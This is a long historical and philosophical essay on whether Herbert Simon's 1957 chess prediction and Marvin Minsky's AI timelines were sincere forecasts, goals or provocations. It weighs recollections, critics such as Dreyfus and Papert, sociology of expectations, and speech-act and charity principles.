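Simon's prediction had only one condition, which concerned the rules of chess. It was otherwise like a builder's plain promise to finish a kitchen by June. If the builder explains in July that he had expected to hire two more carpenters, the explanation may be true and may make his customers more sympathetic, but it doesn't change what he promised. His position would be different if he had said "June, if I can find two carpenters".

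Some invented numbers make the difference clearer. Suppose that in 1957 Simon thought there was an 80% chance of a big rise in effort, a 70% chance of a computer champion by 1967 if it came, and a 5% chance if it didn't. His overall chance of a champion would have been:

0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.57.

That is above even odds, so he could sincerely have predicted a champion without mentioning effort. If he had thought the rise in effort only 60% likely, the overall figure would have been 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.05, or 0.44, and he should have stated the condition or made no prediction. So if the alibi is accurate, he was probably quite confident that other people would take up computer chess. His prediction then combined a forecast about machines with one about researchers, and the forecast about researchers was wrong.

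Some evidence supports the claim that the effort never came. The chess master Hans Berliner, who later became a leading figure in computer chess, was still writing his first program in his spare time at IBM in 1967, the year of the deadline. Simon also didn't invent this kind of excuse for Stewart, since he had already made a similar complaint about a different field. In *Two Heads Are Better than One*, Simon (1987) wrote that early applications of AI to management "were not followed up", a line Mirowski quotes.

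Simon's own laboratory contributed little of the missing effort. In January 1956, he wrote to the Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot that he and Newell were putting chess aside for a while, because too much of a player's work was visual and unconscious. They did almost no chess research until about the time of the speech. When they resumed, they were trying to find out how people play, and the program they wrote lost to a ten-year-old ("a pretty bright one", Simon told Stewart). A later program that he wrote with his student George Baylor was very good at finding checkmates, but Simon himself said it was useless at the rest of the game.

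Simon's own research makes the programmatic reading harder to defend for chess. If he had meant the championship as a goal, he would probably have steered his students towards it, or at least towards programs that could win. He left that to others and studied human players. This is consistent with making a forecast, since someone can predict a cure for a disease while working on something else.

It is also doubtful that more effort would have been enough, so the prediction might well have failed even if we score it as a conditional one. Simon told Stewart that the best chess computer of 1994 could examine 50 million positions before making a move. If computing power doubles every two years, it grows by a factor of about 11,600 from 1967 to 1994, so a comparable machine in 1967 would have managed about 4,300 positions. Simon could have answered that grandmasters seldom consider more than 100,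 and that a program with good enough heuristics would need no more. But programmers didn't know how to choose those 100 positions as a grandmaster does, and Deep Blue finally won by speed. A large budget in the 1960s would have paid for bigger machines and more programmers, but the programmers might still not have learned how to choose the positions.

### What Berliner and Baylor remembered

Simon gave Berliner a different defence, according to Berliner's recollections, which Chessprogramming wiki's *Herbert Simon* reprints along with Baylor's. Berliner had laughed at the prediction when he first learned of it, because he knew too much about chess to believe it, and he thought it "not a very scientific thing to do". In 1969 he became a graduate student at Simon's university, Carnegie Mellon. When they discussed the prediction in later years, Simon always told him that science needed such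 predictions because "they galvanized the field toward certain important goals". Simon would also mention Leonardo da Vinci's drawings of human flight.

Simon's comparison of his chess prediction to Leonardo's flying machines is the best evidence in his testimony for the programmatic reading, and it also gives some support to the provocative reading. Leonardo set no date for his machines, and his drawings are admirable even though none of the machines flew. Simon seems to have been saying that his prediction's value didn't depend on whether it came true.

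Berliner objected that a scientist shouldn't have made the prediction. Simon answered that such predictions do science good. That is a reason for making the prediction publicly, but it leaves open whether he expected a computer chess champion by 1967. A mayor who forecasts a million passengers in a new tram line's first year may want to encourage local businesses and may also have got the figure from her engineers.

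Simon was also speaking after he had missed the deadline, when he had good reason to find some other merit in the prediction. This defence is also hard to reconcile with the excuse he later gave Stewart. If the prediction had galvanised researchers, effort on computer chess should have risen, but in 1994 Simon complained that it hadn't risen nearly enough. Perhaps he thought the prediction had galvanised AI research in general but not work on chess. Richard Greenblatt's work at MIT, not Simon's prediction, encouraged Berliner to write a program.

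Berliner misremembers some details. He places the speech in 1956 and calls it Simon's inaugural address as president of the Operations Research Society of America. According to the abstract of the printed version by Simon and Newell, it was a banquet address on 14 November 1957. Berliner also recalls that Simon based the prediction on articles about his and Newell's chess program, but the two had barely gone back to the program when Simon spoke, and they described it in print the following year.

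Berliner hadn't attended the event he misdescribes, and he was writing more than forty years later, in a tribute after Simon's death. He is more likely to be right about the conversations on galvanising the field, because he took part in them and recalls Simon making the point repeatedly. I would trust him on Simon's general argument but not on the exact words. Simon's own recollections need the same caution, since he misquoted his predictions to Stewart. He was aware of the problem. In his autobiography, he repeats a student's story that he once walked into class and announced that he and Newell had invented a thinking machine, but he adds, "If, indeed, I did say that".

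Baylor was an undergraduate and chess player when he met Simon in 1959 or 1960, and Simon soon hired him to work on chess machines. For his doctorate, Baylor chose to simulate mental imagery instead, though he knew Simon would have preferred him to continue with chess because, as Baylor explains, Simon "was stuck with his prediction".

Baylor was guessing at Simon's motives, and Simon had other reasons to like chess, which he compared to the fruit flies that geneticists study. But Baylor was working with Simon as the deadline approached, and he remembered Simon still feeling bound by what he had said. People don't usually feel stuck with a remark they made to liven up a dinner, which suggests that Simon meant the prediction seriously. They may feel stuck with a goal, though, so Baylor's phrase is weaker evidence about whether Simon meant a forecast or a plan.

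Across these accounts, Simon gave several excuses for the chess date, and they don't all fit together. He said that the time frame was a bit short, that other people hadn't made the effort, and that such predictions are good for science. He never said in them that he hadn't expected a computer champion within ten years, although by the 1990s that would have been the easiest defence. His remark to Stewart that he had been counting on a huge increase in effort only makes sense if he had expected a champion by then. The testimony therefore favours the literal reading of the chess date, though according to Berliner, Simon was also glad to have the prediction stir people up. It is weaker evidence about his predictions on music, theorems and psychology, because Simon believed those had come true and never had to explain what he had been thinking.

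Simon knew he was a bad loser. As a high school student in Milwaukee, he played chess in the evenings with Arpad Elo, who later devised the chess rating system. One night he lost as usual, studied the game at home and found a bishop move that would have won easily. When he pointed this out the next evening, Elo replied, "Oh, but our game was last night."

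## What Minsky later said he had meant

Minsky denied making his most famous prediction, the three to eight years that *Life* printed in 1970, whereas Simon always agreed that he had made the predictions people asked him about. Minsky later gave a very different account of what he had believed at the time. His public statements from before the magazine quoted him are the best check on that account.

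Nobody disputes Minsky's remarks at the 1961 panel discussion, which Muehlhauser reproduces. Minsky called himself "very optimistic about the eventual outcome" of work on machine problem-solving and said that machines might surpass us "within our lifetime". He was 33 and could expect to live another forty or fifty years, so he meant that it might happen before about 2011. He added that he believed Simon and his colleagues shared this view, which is slight extra evidence that Simon's optimism was real, since it comes from another insider.

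John Pierce, the panel's sceptic from Bell Labs, was less sure how seriously to take it all, and heard Minsky's forecasts as a kind of play. He called it "good clean fun" to talk about future things that nobody can disprove, and said he was pleased to see everyone enjoying himself.

Minsky was more guarded when he wrote for engineers. In *Steps Toward Artificial Intelligence*, a long survey of the field that their professional society received in October 1960, he wrote that people were "on the threshold of an era" that intelligent machines would strongly influence and quite possibly dominate. He gave no date, because his purpose was "not to guess about what the future may bring", and he described the theorems that machines had proved so far as rather undistinguished. By 1967 he was "convinced" that a generation would be enough. His public statements had become firmer, but none of them implied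 a machine in less than about two decades.

### Whether Minsky said "three to eight years"

In *Meet Shaky, the First Electronic Person*, Darrach (1970) wrote that Minsky had recently given him the three-to-eight-year forecast "with quiet certitude". The machine would read Shakespeare, grease a car, play office politics, tell a joke and have a fight. It would then begin to educate itself and reach genius level within months. If the quotation is right, Minsky had cut his estimate from at least 22 years to at most eight since writing his textbook.

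Pamela McCorduck reports that Minsky was "so exercised" that he wrote a long rebuttal, denying quotations that Darrach had attributed to him. Daniel Crevier, another historian of AI, writes that Minsky vehemently denied the statement when he saw it in print and issued a letter denouncing the article. Muehlhauser, who quotes both historians, was still asking in 2016 whether anyone had a copy of the rebuttal. Without the rebuttal, we don't know whether Minsky gave a date of his own in place of Darrach's.

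Minsky's denial is more credible because he made it before 1973, the earliest date in the quotation, and so had no missed deadline to explain away. But he had another reason to deny it, since a wild promise in a mass magazine could embarrass him in front of colleagues whether or not he had made it.

Minsky's complaint is more believable because someone else in the article made a similar one. Bert Raphael, a leader of the robot project at the Stanford Research Institute, told McCorduck that many of the direct quotes were "imaginary or completely out of context". He also disputed the opening scene, in which Darrach describes following the robot down a corridor at about four miles an hour while it looked in at each open door, until it found a platform in the fourth room and pushed a block off it. According to Raphael, his team was changing computer systems throughout Darrach's visit and never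 demonstrated anything for him. Crevier adds that the robot could barely get along a straight corridor.

Darrach also misspelled the robot's name throughout (it was Shakey) and called Alan Turing "Ronald". These errors are weak evidence that he misquoted anyone, since a reporter can get names wrong and still quote accurately. The corridor scene damages his credibility much more, because if Raphael is right, Darrach invented something he claimed to have watched.

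Raphael's two charges would affect Minsky's date differently. If Darrach made up the quotation, Minsky gave no forecast. If Darrach took it out of context, Minsky may have said "three to eight years" with a condition, such as a huge budget, or about a less capable machine.

In Darrach's favour, he says he checked the prophecy with other people in the field. Many of them found the timetable only "somewhat wishful", and "give us 15 years" was a common remark. That would mean 1985, sooner than Minsky's own textbook implied. If researchers really answered like this, they didn't think the forecast absurd or out of character. But Darrach names none of them, and he is the only source for both the check and the quotation. He may also have favoured short timetables himself, since he states on his own authority that a chess program at MIT would "probably master the masters" in four or five years.

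The article also describes a project that fits badly with the forecast. That autumn, Minsky and his colleague Seymour Papert had begun a two-year attempt to teach a computer to understand nursery rhymes. Papert said it took a page of instructions to tell the machine that when Mary had a little lamb, she didn't have it for lunch. The shortest version of the timetable left about a year after the project's planned end to progress from nursery rhymes to Shakespeare.

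Minsky might also have given the date without meaning it. In *Why AI Pioneer Marvin Minsky Called Me "Racist"*, the science writer John Horgan (2026) recalls that when he went to interview Minsky in 1993, a former associate begged him not to take advantage of Minsky's outrageous remarks. The associate advised him to ask whether Minsky meant them, and said that "if he doesn't say it three times you shouldn't use it". Darrach doesn't report asking Minsky to repeat the date. But he did notice Minsky smiling after Minsky called the brain a computer made of meat, so his description of Minsky's "quiet certitude" may be a real observation, or it may be decoration.

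Some invented numbers give an idea of how much is left. Suppose nine in ten direct quotations in a magazine like *Life* are roughly right, which makes the starting odds 9 to 1 in Darrach's favour. Suppose a misquoted scientist is three times as likely as a correctly quoted one to issue an immediate written denial, and that complaints like Raphael's are four times as likely when a reporter has been inventing quotations. The odds become:

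9 × 1/3 × 1/4 = 0.75 to 1.

That gives about a 43% chance that Minsky said it. If there is an even chance that he meant it, given that he said it, the chance that the quotation records a sincere forecast falls to about 21%. Other assumptions would give other answers, but they would have to be very favorable to Darrach before anyone could safely score the date as Minsky's. The same doubt applies to another often-quoted line from the article, in which Minsky is quoted as saying that the machines might decide to keep us as pets.

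### "Four to four hundred years"

Minsky gave his own account of his views in an interview for *HAL's Legacy* (1997), a book that compares real computers with HAL, the computer in the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*. He said that Darrach's quotation was "made up". He said he had believed in "realism", as summarised by John McCarthy's comment that if researchers worked really hard, they would have an intelligent system in four to four hundred years.

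This is a conditional forecast, so it fits the programmatic reading, and its range is so wide that nobody could have proved him wrong before 2370. Muehlhauser looked for signs that Minsky had held this view in 1970, but the earliest he found was a 1981 article in which Minsky said McCarthy had told a reporter that a truly intelligent machine could happen in "four to 400 years". McCarthy's own earliest remark of the kind was the 1977 one about 1.7 Einsteins, in which he said five to 500 years. He gave the same range for domestic robots in 1978.

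Minsky was probably half remembering the 1977 remark, since McCarthy also made that remark to a reporter. If so, the joke came seven years after the *Life* article, and Minsky couldn't have had it in mind in 1970. He could still have held the belief before McCarthy found a good way to put it.

McCarthy had said something similar seriously before he made the joke. In a 1975 memorandum, *The Present Scientific Situation in Artificial Intelligence*, he wrote that nobody understood intelligence well enough to define a development programme with a substantial chance of producing high general intelligence "in a specific time". He thought the problem was probably about as hard as creating an artificial animal that had chosen characteristics and would breed true. He had been telling colleagues since at least 1972 that nobody knew how long it would take.

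This dates the belief to within two years of the *Life* article, but it was McCarthy's belief, and he worked at Stanford. The mood at Minsky's laboratory seems to have been more hopeful. The computer designer Danny Hillis, whom McCorduck quotes, visited as a freshman in 1974 and found AI in a state of "explosive growth". By the time he joined as a graduate student a few years later, the problems "were looking more difficult". McCarthy's realism may also have come from disappointment. In 2006 he said that the field's founding workshop in 1956 had fallen short of his expectations mainly because AI was "harder than we thought".

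Side by side, Minsky's statements look like this:

| When he spoke | What he said | Period covered |
|---|---|---|
| 1961 | Machines may surpass us within our lifetime | Up to about 2011 |
| 1967 | Problem substantially solved within a generation | By about 1992 to 1997 |
| 1970 (disputed) | Average human intelligence in three to eight years | 1973 to 1978 |
| 1981 | Four to 400 years, quoting McCarthy | 1985 to 2381 |
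| 1997, about his views around 1970 | Four to four hundred years, with really hard work | 1974 to 2370 |

The wide range is hard to square with the 1967 sentence. Suppose Minsky had spread his credence over the four to four hundred years so that each doubling of the time was equally likely to bring the machine. His chance of seeing it within thirty years would have been:

log(30/4) / log(400/4) ≈ 0.44.

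For a generation of 25 years, the chance is about 40%. Someone who puts the chance below one half should not write "I am convinced". Minsky could have been 90% sure that it would take no more than thirty years and still have allowed a small chance that it would take as long as four hundred, but then "four to four hundred years" would be a strange summary of his view.

Minsky may have grown more cautious between 1967 and 1970. In an interview with the Boston broadcaster WGBH in about 1990, he described trying to get a computer with a camera to recognise wooden blocks. One program would find three blocks in ten and another would find five, often different ones. He and Papert came to think that they should find ways to manage several fairly good vision programs instead of looking for one very good one. He dated the idea to the late 1960s. These difficulties could well have made him less sure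 of his forecast of a generation. In that case, his later account might fairly describe his views in 1970, and the forecast in his textbook would have been sincere, though he had since dropped it.

### Why there was no HAL

Minsky advised Kubrick on *2001*. According to David Stork, who interviewed Minsky for *HAL's Legacy*, Kubrick asked him countless questions about what computers might be able to do 33 years later. In Web of Stories' *Advising Stanley Kubrick on "2001"*, Minsky remembers saying of the computers, "I doubt that they'll understand what they're saying very well."

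If he did tell Kubrick this in the 1960s, he was contradicting his textbook, which listed ordinary language among the things machines were beginning to handle and expected few compartments of intellect to remain beyond them by the mid-1990s. It would be the best evidence that he had exaggerated his confidence for his students. But he gave this account decades later, when he could point out that his doubt had "turned out to be true", and people remember their good guesses more readily than their bad ones.

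Minsky's explanations of what went wrong are more useful, because he gave some of them before the generation had passed. He told WGBH that researchers had found "to our surprise" that talking like a child was much harder for a machine than doing expert mathematics. A program by his student James Slagle solved calculus problems with about a hundred rules, and in about 1960 it got an A on the calculus part of an MIT exam. Minsky now thought a machine might have to know a hundred thousand things to talk to a small child.

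Minsky's surprise implies that he had expected the problem to be easier. In the 1960s, he had seen a machine use a hundred rules to do the work of an MIT student. It was natural to suppose that matching a four-year-old would take fewer, so a generation would have seemed like plenty of time. This explanation supports the literal reading of the 1967 date, because it attributes the delay to a mistake about how hard the problem was.

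Minsky also blamed other researchers. He told WGBH that the field had got "addicted" to expert systems, programs that apply a specialist's rules to a narrow subject. He believed ordinary thinking uses many ways of representing knowledge at once, and that the important job was to build managers that choose among them. He didn't consider this very hard, "but, for some reason, no one works on it". In 1993 he told Horgan that AI had faltered through "physics envy", a wish to reduce the brain to simple formulas. He also said he didn't think MIT's AI laboratory, which he had founded, was then a serious research institution. In talks and essays around 2001, when people were asking why HAL didn't exist yet, he was still arguing that researchers had stopped working on the central problems of common sense.

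Minsky had made the same complaint before the anniversary. Muehlhauser quotes a 1984 *Fortune* article in which Minsky and another AI researcher, Roger Schank, argued that expert systems mostly used twenty-year-old techniques. The article appeared at least eight years before Minsky's deadline.

The complaint resembles Simon's excuse that researchers never made the expected effort on computer chess, and it has the same weakness. Minsky's 1967 sentence did not make the date conditional on what researchers chose to work on. He may have assumed that they would stay with the central problems, but if so, he was wrong about them, and his readers could not have known that the date depended on what researchers did.

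Minsky's condition is also much harder to test than Simon's. Simon was talking about the amount of effort, which a historian could measure. AI had plenty of money by the 1980s, and the industry grew from a few million dollars in 1980 to billions in 1988, according to a standard textbook that Muehlhauser quotes. But Minsky objected to the kind of research the money funded, and nobody can refute his prediction unless researchers do exactly the work he wanted.

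Minsky also knew firsthand that some researchers had worked on common sense. By his own account in the WGBH interview, his laboratory had tried to get machines to understand children's stories, as had Schank's students at Yale. He also corrected the story that he had put a graduate student in charge of the vision project. He gave the job to a freshman, Gerald Sussman, for one summer because he thought everyone else must be on the wrong track, and he said Sussman "didn't do worse than the others". So people at MIT did work on the things that children find easy, but they made slow progress. Neglect can explain part of the delay, but much of it seems to come from the difficulty that had surprised Minsky.

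Minsky could have written a conditional forecast in 1967 if he had wanted to. He later told WGBH he wished that a hundred people were working on the managers. At a hypothetical rate of fifty pieces of knowledge per person per year, a hundred people could give a machine its hundred thousand pieces in twenty years, or about a generation. "With a hundred good people, within a generation" would have been a clear programmatic date, but his textbook contains nothing like it.

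### What other computer scientists expected

Minsky's contemporaries had disagreed about thinking machines for years and treated the question as a matter of belief. At the 1961 panel, Claude Shannon described a chart on which the mathematician Ed Moore had arranged computer scientists by how closely they thought machines resembled the brain. It ran from people who saw computers as glorified slide rules, on the right, to people who felt that computers were already close to thinking, on the left. Moore had put Shannon "a little left of center".

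A survey soon put numbers on the spread. Michie (1973), in *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence*, reported the opinions of 67 British and American computer scientists working in or close to the field. Firschein, Fischler and colleagues (1973), in *Forecasting and assessing the impact of artificial intelligence on society*, presented the same results more readably. The question was when computers would show intelligence at the adult human level:

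| Expected time from 1972 | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| 20 years or less | 27% |
| 20 to 50 years | 32% |
| More than 50 years | 42% |

As AI Impacts' *Michie Survey* points out, Michie says little about the method, and he may not have run the poll himself. We therefore can't tell how well the 67 represented their colleagues. But 27% of them is about 18 people, and they had little reason to exaggerate, since one answer in a poll wouldn't help anyone win an argument with a philosopher. If the respondents had wanted to make their field look promising to funders, far fewer would have chosen more than fifty years. The short dates were probably the sincere opinion of a minority.

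The survey also makes Darrach's check look doubtful. Nearly three-quarters of its respondents in 1972 expected to wait more than twenty years. If "give us 15 years" was a common remark in 1970, Darrach must have been talking mostly to optimists.

Minsky's textbook date was less extreme. A generation from 1967 ended between 1992 and 1997, 20 to 25 years after the survey. If the answers in the middle group were evenly spread, about 68% to 73% of the respondents expected human-level machines later than that. The comparison is rough because "substantially solved" might require less than a machine at the adult human level. Still, Minsky's date was well within the range of opinion, and about 18 other specialists would have found it reasonable or even late.

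The respondents apparently had no way to say how confident they were. Someone who chose twenty years may have thought it only slightly more likely than not. Minsky had written that he was convinced, and his confidence may have been more unusual than his date.

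## How critics and historians read the dates, and what charity allows

Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher at MIT, thought that most AI researchers were far too confident, and he explained why in an informal talk at the RAND Corporation in August 1964. He turned the talk into a report, *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (Dreyfus, 1965). He printed all four of Simon's predictions near the start and read them as forecasts. He hoped that researchers would meet in November 1967, on the tenth anniversary of Simon's speech, "to measure their vision against reality".

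### Critics who took the dates literally

Dreyfus was writing two years before the deadline, too early to say that Simon had missed it, so he compared the predictions with the existing programs. In 1955 Newell had called the mechanisms for playing chess so complicated that nobody could predict whether they would work. A year later, a group at Los Alamos had a program that could beat a beginner on a reduced board, and in 1957 a program for the IBM 704 played two "passable amateur games" on a full one. Dreyfus thought progress then stopped. Newell, Shaw and Simon's program had not improved since it lost to the ten-year-old in 1960, and the only gain in nine years seemed to be that machines now played badly on the full 64 squares instead of 36.

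Dreyfus found the same early success and sudden difficulty elsewhere. In 1960 Herbert Gelernter, whose program proved theorems in school geometry, wrote that hardly any expert would dispute that machines would be proving interesting theorems in number theory three years later, but by 1963 they weren't. Five government agencies had spent about $16 million on machine translation in ten years, with poor results. Dreyfus thought programs lacked abilities people use all the time, such as tolerating ambiguity and telling the essential from the accidental.

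Dreyfus expanded the report into a book in 1972, after Simon's deadline had passed. The first part of a later edition, *What Computers Still Can't Do* (Dreyfus, 1992), is titled "Ten Years of Research in Artificial Intelligence (1957–1967)", the same ten years that Simon had allowed.

Dreyfus's case depends less on the literal reading than he made it seem, because his main evidence is the programs' poor performance. Even if Simon had announced the chess championship only as a goal, a program's loss to a child three years later would still have been a sign that the methods weren't working. The dates also show how wrong the founders' expectations were, but only if the founders meant the dates literally. Muehlhauser, who had expected Dreyfus's report to be unimpressive, judged that its criticisms of 1960s methods were largely correct, and for roughly the right reasons. One can agree with him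 about the methods and still doubt that Simon meant ten years.

Dreyfus accused Simon of misleading people about results, but he never suggested that Simon disbelieved the ten-year prediction when he announced it. Dreyfus claimed that Simon and his colleagues kept quiet about their program's defeats, and that Simon published an article in 1962 that made the chess prediction look almost fulfilled.

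Minsky's colleague Seymour Papert pointed out in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* (1968), a furious draft reply, that Dreyfus "does not directly criticise Simon for this optimism". He then rebutted the charge of concealment. The 1962 article was about rules that helped people find winning combinations, so it had no reason to report on chess machines. Four months later, Newell, Shaw and Simon described the existing programs in print as mediocre, and Dreyfus himself quoted them. Papert is clearly right on this point, since people hiding a failure don't usually publish it within months.

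Papert dated his draft January 1968, two months after the deadline for Simon's chess prediction. He was defending Simon against what he considered defamation, so he had good reason to say that Simon had only set a goal or had been teasing. He said neither, and instead wrote of "Simon's original optimism". This is weak evidence that Simon meant the date literally, because Papert was answering a charge of dishonesty and may not have wanted to dwell on a missed date.

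Papert did excuse one late prediction by pointing to a lack of effort. Dreyfus had complained that machines for reading print, supposedly around the corner ten years earlier, still hadn't arrived, while the moon project was well under way. Papert replied that the moon project had about 10,000 times the research budget. He also thought that no equally gifted programmer had worked as hard on chess as Arthur Samuel of IBM had on checkers. This lends some support to the excuse about chess that Simon gave Stewart 26 years later. But Papert was explaining why checkers programs were better. He didn't claim that Simon's date had depended on how hard people worked.

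Joseph Weizenbaum, who wrote ELIZA, took a different claim by Simon and Newell literally. They had said that there were already machines that think, learn and create, and that their range would match the human mind's in the "visible future". Weizenbaum quoted this as an example of computer enthusiasts' earlier boasts in 1983, when he reviewed Edward Feigenbaum and Pamela McCorduck's book about Japan's plan to build intelligent computers within a decade for The New York Review of Books. He called this ambition as absurd in 1983 as it had been 25 years earlier.

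Weizenbaum left out the four dated predictions, which would have been the easiest to hold against the two men. He had little use for them because he thought the ambition was absurd, whether it was given ten years or a hundred. His review is therefore an example of a critic taking the claim about thinking at face value, but it doesn't help establish whether Simon meant the dates.

Sherry Turkle judged in 1991 that Simon wasn't speaking in a spirit of hyperbole. She wrote that he saw himself as a "pioneer, inventor and missionary" and thought his job was to present AI as sharply and clearly as possible, leaving others to recognise limitations and add caveats. If she is right, Simon's dates were sincere but less cautious than if he had thought it his job to mention the difficulties. However, she was writing about his whole career and had no special evidence about November 1957.

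### What promises do

Some historians and sociologists have asked what early forecasts did for the field. Natale and Ballatore (2020), in *Imagining the thinking machine*, studied how *Scientific American* and *New Scientist* presented AI between 1950 and 1975. They collected about 1,840 articles and read roughly 200 of them closely. When computers couldn't yet do something, writers regularly said they would soon be able to. In 1964, for example, a contributor to *New Scientist* had no doubt that within twenty years a single computer would control the traffic in the busier parts of cities. Both researchers and journalists made such claims.

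Natale and Ballatore call the result a myth, following the media scholar Vincent Mosco, who held that myths are living or dead rather than true or false. They also borrow a rule from the sociology of science that one should explain true and false beliefs by the same types of cause. This helps keep a historian from explaining Simon's chess prediction by vanity and a successful prediction by insight. But it also means they don't need to find out whether any particular forecaster was sincere, because a magazine can spread a prediction just as easily when the forecaster doesn't believe it.

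Ballatore and Natale (2023), in *Technological failures, controversies and the myth of AI*, list five core beliefs behind the myth, one of which is that people can build a thinking machine in the near future. When they describe individuals, they sound much like the literal readers, as when they write of Minsky's "absolute belief" in the myth. They also argue that disputes with sceptics helped to keep the myth alive. Dreyfus may have done the same for Simon's dates, since he introduced them to philosophers who would not have read *Operations Research*.

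Sociologists of expectations have studied more directly how promises attract people and money. In *Promising technology*, Van Lente (1993) followed a research project at the chemical company AKZO, the rise of membrane technology, and the international race to develop high-definition television. His central claim is that promises turn into requirements. If an engineer tells her managers that a new membrane could halve the cost of purifying water, they might give her a budget and ask the following year why the cost hasn't halved. A rival firm that hears of the project might decide it needs one too.

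Brown and Michael (2003), in *A Sociology of Expectations*, add that promises matter especially when nobody has yet shown that a technology is useful and investors have to keep paying. Borup, Brown, van Lente and colleagues (2006) presented the approach in a journal editorial, *The sociology of expectations in science and technology*. The Expectations Network, a group of scholars who have worked on such questions since 2002, writes in *About the network* that as a field matures, the early hype often turns out to have been out of all proportion to the outcome.

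Parts of Simon's story fit what these sociologists describe, though they weren't writing about him. His student George Baylor thought Simon was "stuck with his prediction" and kept wanting work on chess because of it, which is van Lente's mechanism on a very small scale. But the fit is loose, since nobody had given Simon money because of the prediction.

The best evidence that AI researchers sometimes promised more than they believed comes from Patrick Winston, who ran MIT's AI laboratory after Minsky. In a remark quoted by Muehlhauser, he told *Fortune* in 1982 that when money was hard to get, "we found ourselves locked into ever-increasing exaggeration". But he didn't name anyone or give a year. Simon's listeners at the banquet were operations researchers he wanted to recruit, and Turing published in a philosophy journal, an unlikely place to seek funding.

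The effects of a forecast are generally poor evidence of what the forecaster believed. Suppose that a ten-year date draws new people into a field 60% of the time, whether or not the speaker believes it. Learning that it drew people in would then not change the odds that he believed it.

The sociologists' work may better explain why people remember certain forecasts. If ten researchers sincerely expect human-level machines in 10, 20, 30 and so on up to 100 years, their average forecast is 55 years. If journalists quote only the two shortest, readers will see an average of 15 years, and the field will seem to have made wild promises. This kind of hype can arise even when no one chooses a date for effect.

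### In saying and by saying

In his lectures *How to Do Things with Words*, published in 1962, the Oxford philosopher J. L. Austin distinguished what a speaker does in saying something from what he brings about by saying it. When a farmer tells some walkers that there is a bull in the field, he is warning them, and he may also scare them into going home. He controls the warning fairly well but has less control over its effect, since the walkers might ignore him.

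Austin's distinction removes much of the apparent conflict between the critics and the sociologists. Dreyfus and Papert took Simon to be predicting, which is a claim about what he did in speaking. Van Lente studied what people bring about by making promises. A historian can accept both that Simon made a sincere prediction and that it recruited researchers or annoyed psychologists. Someone who reads the prediction as programmatic or provocative contradicts the literal reading only if they deny that Simon was predicting.

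John Searle developed Austin's theory in *Speech Acts* (1969) and gave conditions for many such acts. Taken by itself, Simon's sentence about chess is an assertion about the future. It isn't a promise in Searle's sense, because a promise has to concern the speaker's own future conduct, and Simon said that a computer would be champion without saying that he or Newell would build it. To urge is to try to get the listener to do something, and the sentence doesn't mention the listeners.

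A prediction can also be a way of urging people to act. Simon could have been predicting what heuristic programs would do in order to urge operations researchers to take them up, and the date would still be when he expected his predictions to come true.

A wish to persuade is therefore not enough to support the rhetorical readings. The programmatic reading requires evidence that Simon was announcing an aim and that his listeners could tell. The provocative reading would most obviously require evidence that he was teasing or deliberately exaggerating, and that he expected people to notice he didn't quite mean what he said, since otherwise he was misleading them.

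Dreyfus had a similar dispute about a sentence of his own. In 1965 he wrote that "no chess program can play even amateur chess". Papert later arranged for him to play Richard Greenblatt's program at MIT, and Dreyfus lost badly. When a newsletter reprinted the game with his sentence as its only comment, Dreyfus protested that he had been stating a fact, not making a prediction. Papert asked whether the sentence was a mere statement of fact, or "one with an intention and a significance".

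Both had a point. The sentence is in the present tense, so a later program couldn't make it false. But Dreyfus had put it in a report arguing that digital computers would make no significant progress on problems like chess, so readers would naturally take it to mean that such a program wasn't coming soon. Simon's sentence is harder to defend this way because it contains the word "will" and a number of years.

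Papert looked beyond the wording to what Dreyfus was doing with it, an approach the Cambridge historian Quentin Skinner soon recommended for old texts in general. In "Meaning and Understanding in the History of Ideas" (1969), Skinner argued that historians have to recover what an author was doing in writing something, by finding out what others were saying at the time and which conventions the first readers would have recognised. He later gave the example of a policeman who tells a skater that the ice over there is very thin. Someone who understands only the words will miss that the policeman is warning the skater.

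A reader following Skinner's approach would first ask what a dated prediction in the banquet speech would have meant to operations researchers in 1957. Many of them forecast demand for a living so that factories could plan production. They would expect to be able to plan by a numerical forecast and check it later. The banquet was therefore a poor place to give a date that nobody was supposed to believe, although people apply their professional standards less strictly after dinner.

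Skinner also held that we can't say a person meant something if he could never have been brought to accept it as a correct account of what he meant. Simon would surely have accepted that he was predicting and, judging by what he told Hans Berliner about galvanising the field, that he was also recruiting. But he gave no sign that he would have accepted the claim that he didn't expect a computer champion.

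People who collect forecasts to test them follow a different rule. Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, try to extract the most reasonable testable claim from a text, even if its author might disagree with the result. They warn against weakening a claim one likes or strengthening one that one dislikes. Their rule is useful for checking whether a claim held up, while Skinner's is useful for working out what Simon thought he was saying. A reader who confuses the two may judge Simon on a claim he never made, or excuse him from a claim he did make.

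### Simon's chess prediction under charity and humanity

Philosophers have also proposed rules for choosing between interpretations when the evidence fits more than one. Neil Wilson named the principle of charity in 1959. If we don't know whom a speaker means by "Caesar", he suggested, we should pick the person who makes the largest number of the speaker's statements true. W. V. Quine applied the idea to translation in *Word and Object* (1960), arguing that if a translator has people saying startlingly and obviously false things, the mistake is probably the translator's. Donald Davidson went further, claiming that we can't make sense of a speaker at all unless we take most of what he believes to be true.

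The three were mainly concerned with what words mean and what people believe. To use their principle on Simon's date is to stretch it, but readers who feel that so clever a man can't have meant something so wrong are doing roughly that. In its simplest form, charity asks for a reading of the chess prediction that comes out true:

| What Simon might have meant | Did it come true? | What the reading costs |
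|---|---|---|
| A computer will hold the world title by November 1967 | No | Nothing, since this is what he said |
| A computer will hold the title unless the rules bar it | Yes, if the rules did bar computers | The prediction would be true even if no computer could play chess |
| A computer will play respectable tournament chess by then | Yes, by Papert's account of Greenblatt's program | "World champion" no longer means world champion |
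| A computer will be good enough to beat the champion one day | Yes, in 1997 | "Within ten years" has no meaning |
| A computer will hold the title if enough people work on it | Nobody can say | It adds a condition that Simon left out |

Each reading that makes Simon's prediction true strips some of his words of their meaning. The reading in the second row is the cleverest, because it relies on an exception Simon did include. But he can't have wanted the whole prediction to rest on that exception, because it would equally justify predicting that a horse would win the title.

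Charity also gives only limited support to the rhetorical readings. Goals aren't true or false, so reading Simon's prediction as a goal removes a false statement without adding a true one. And Davidson's argument was about the bulk of a person's beliefs. If the speech contained 200 statements and all four predictions failed, 98% of what Simon said could still have been true, so charity shouldn't require a nonliteral reading of the predictions.

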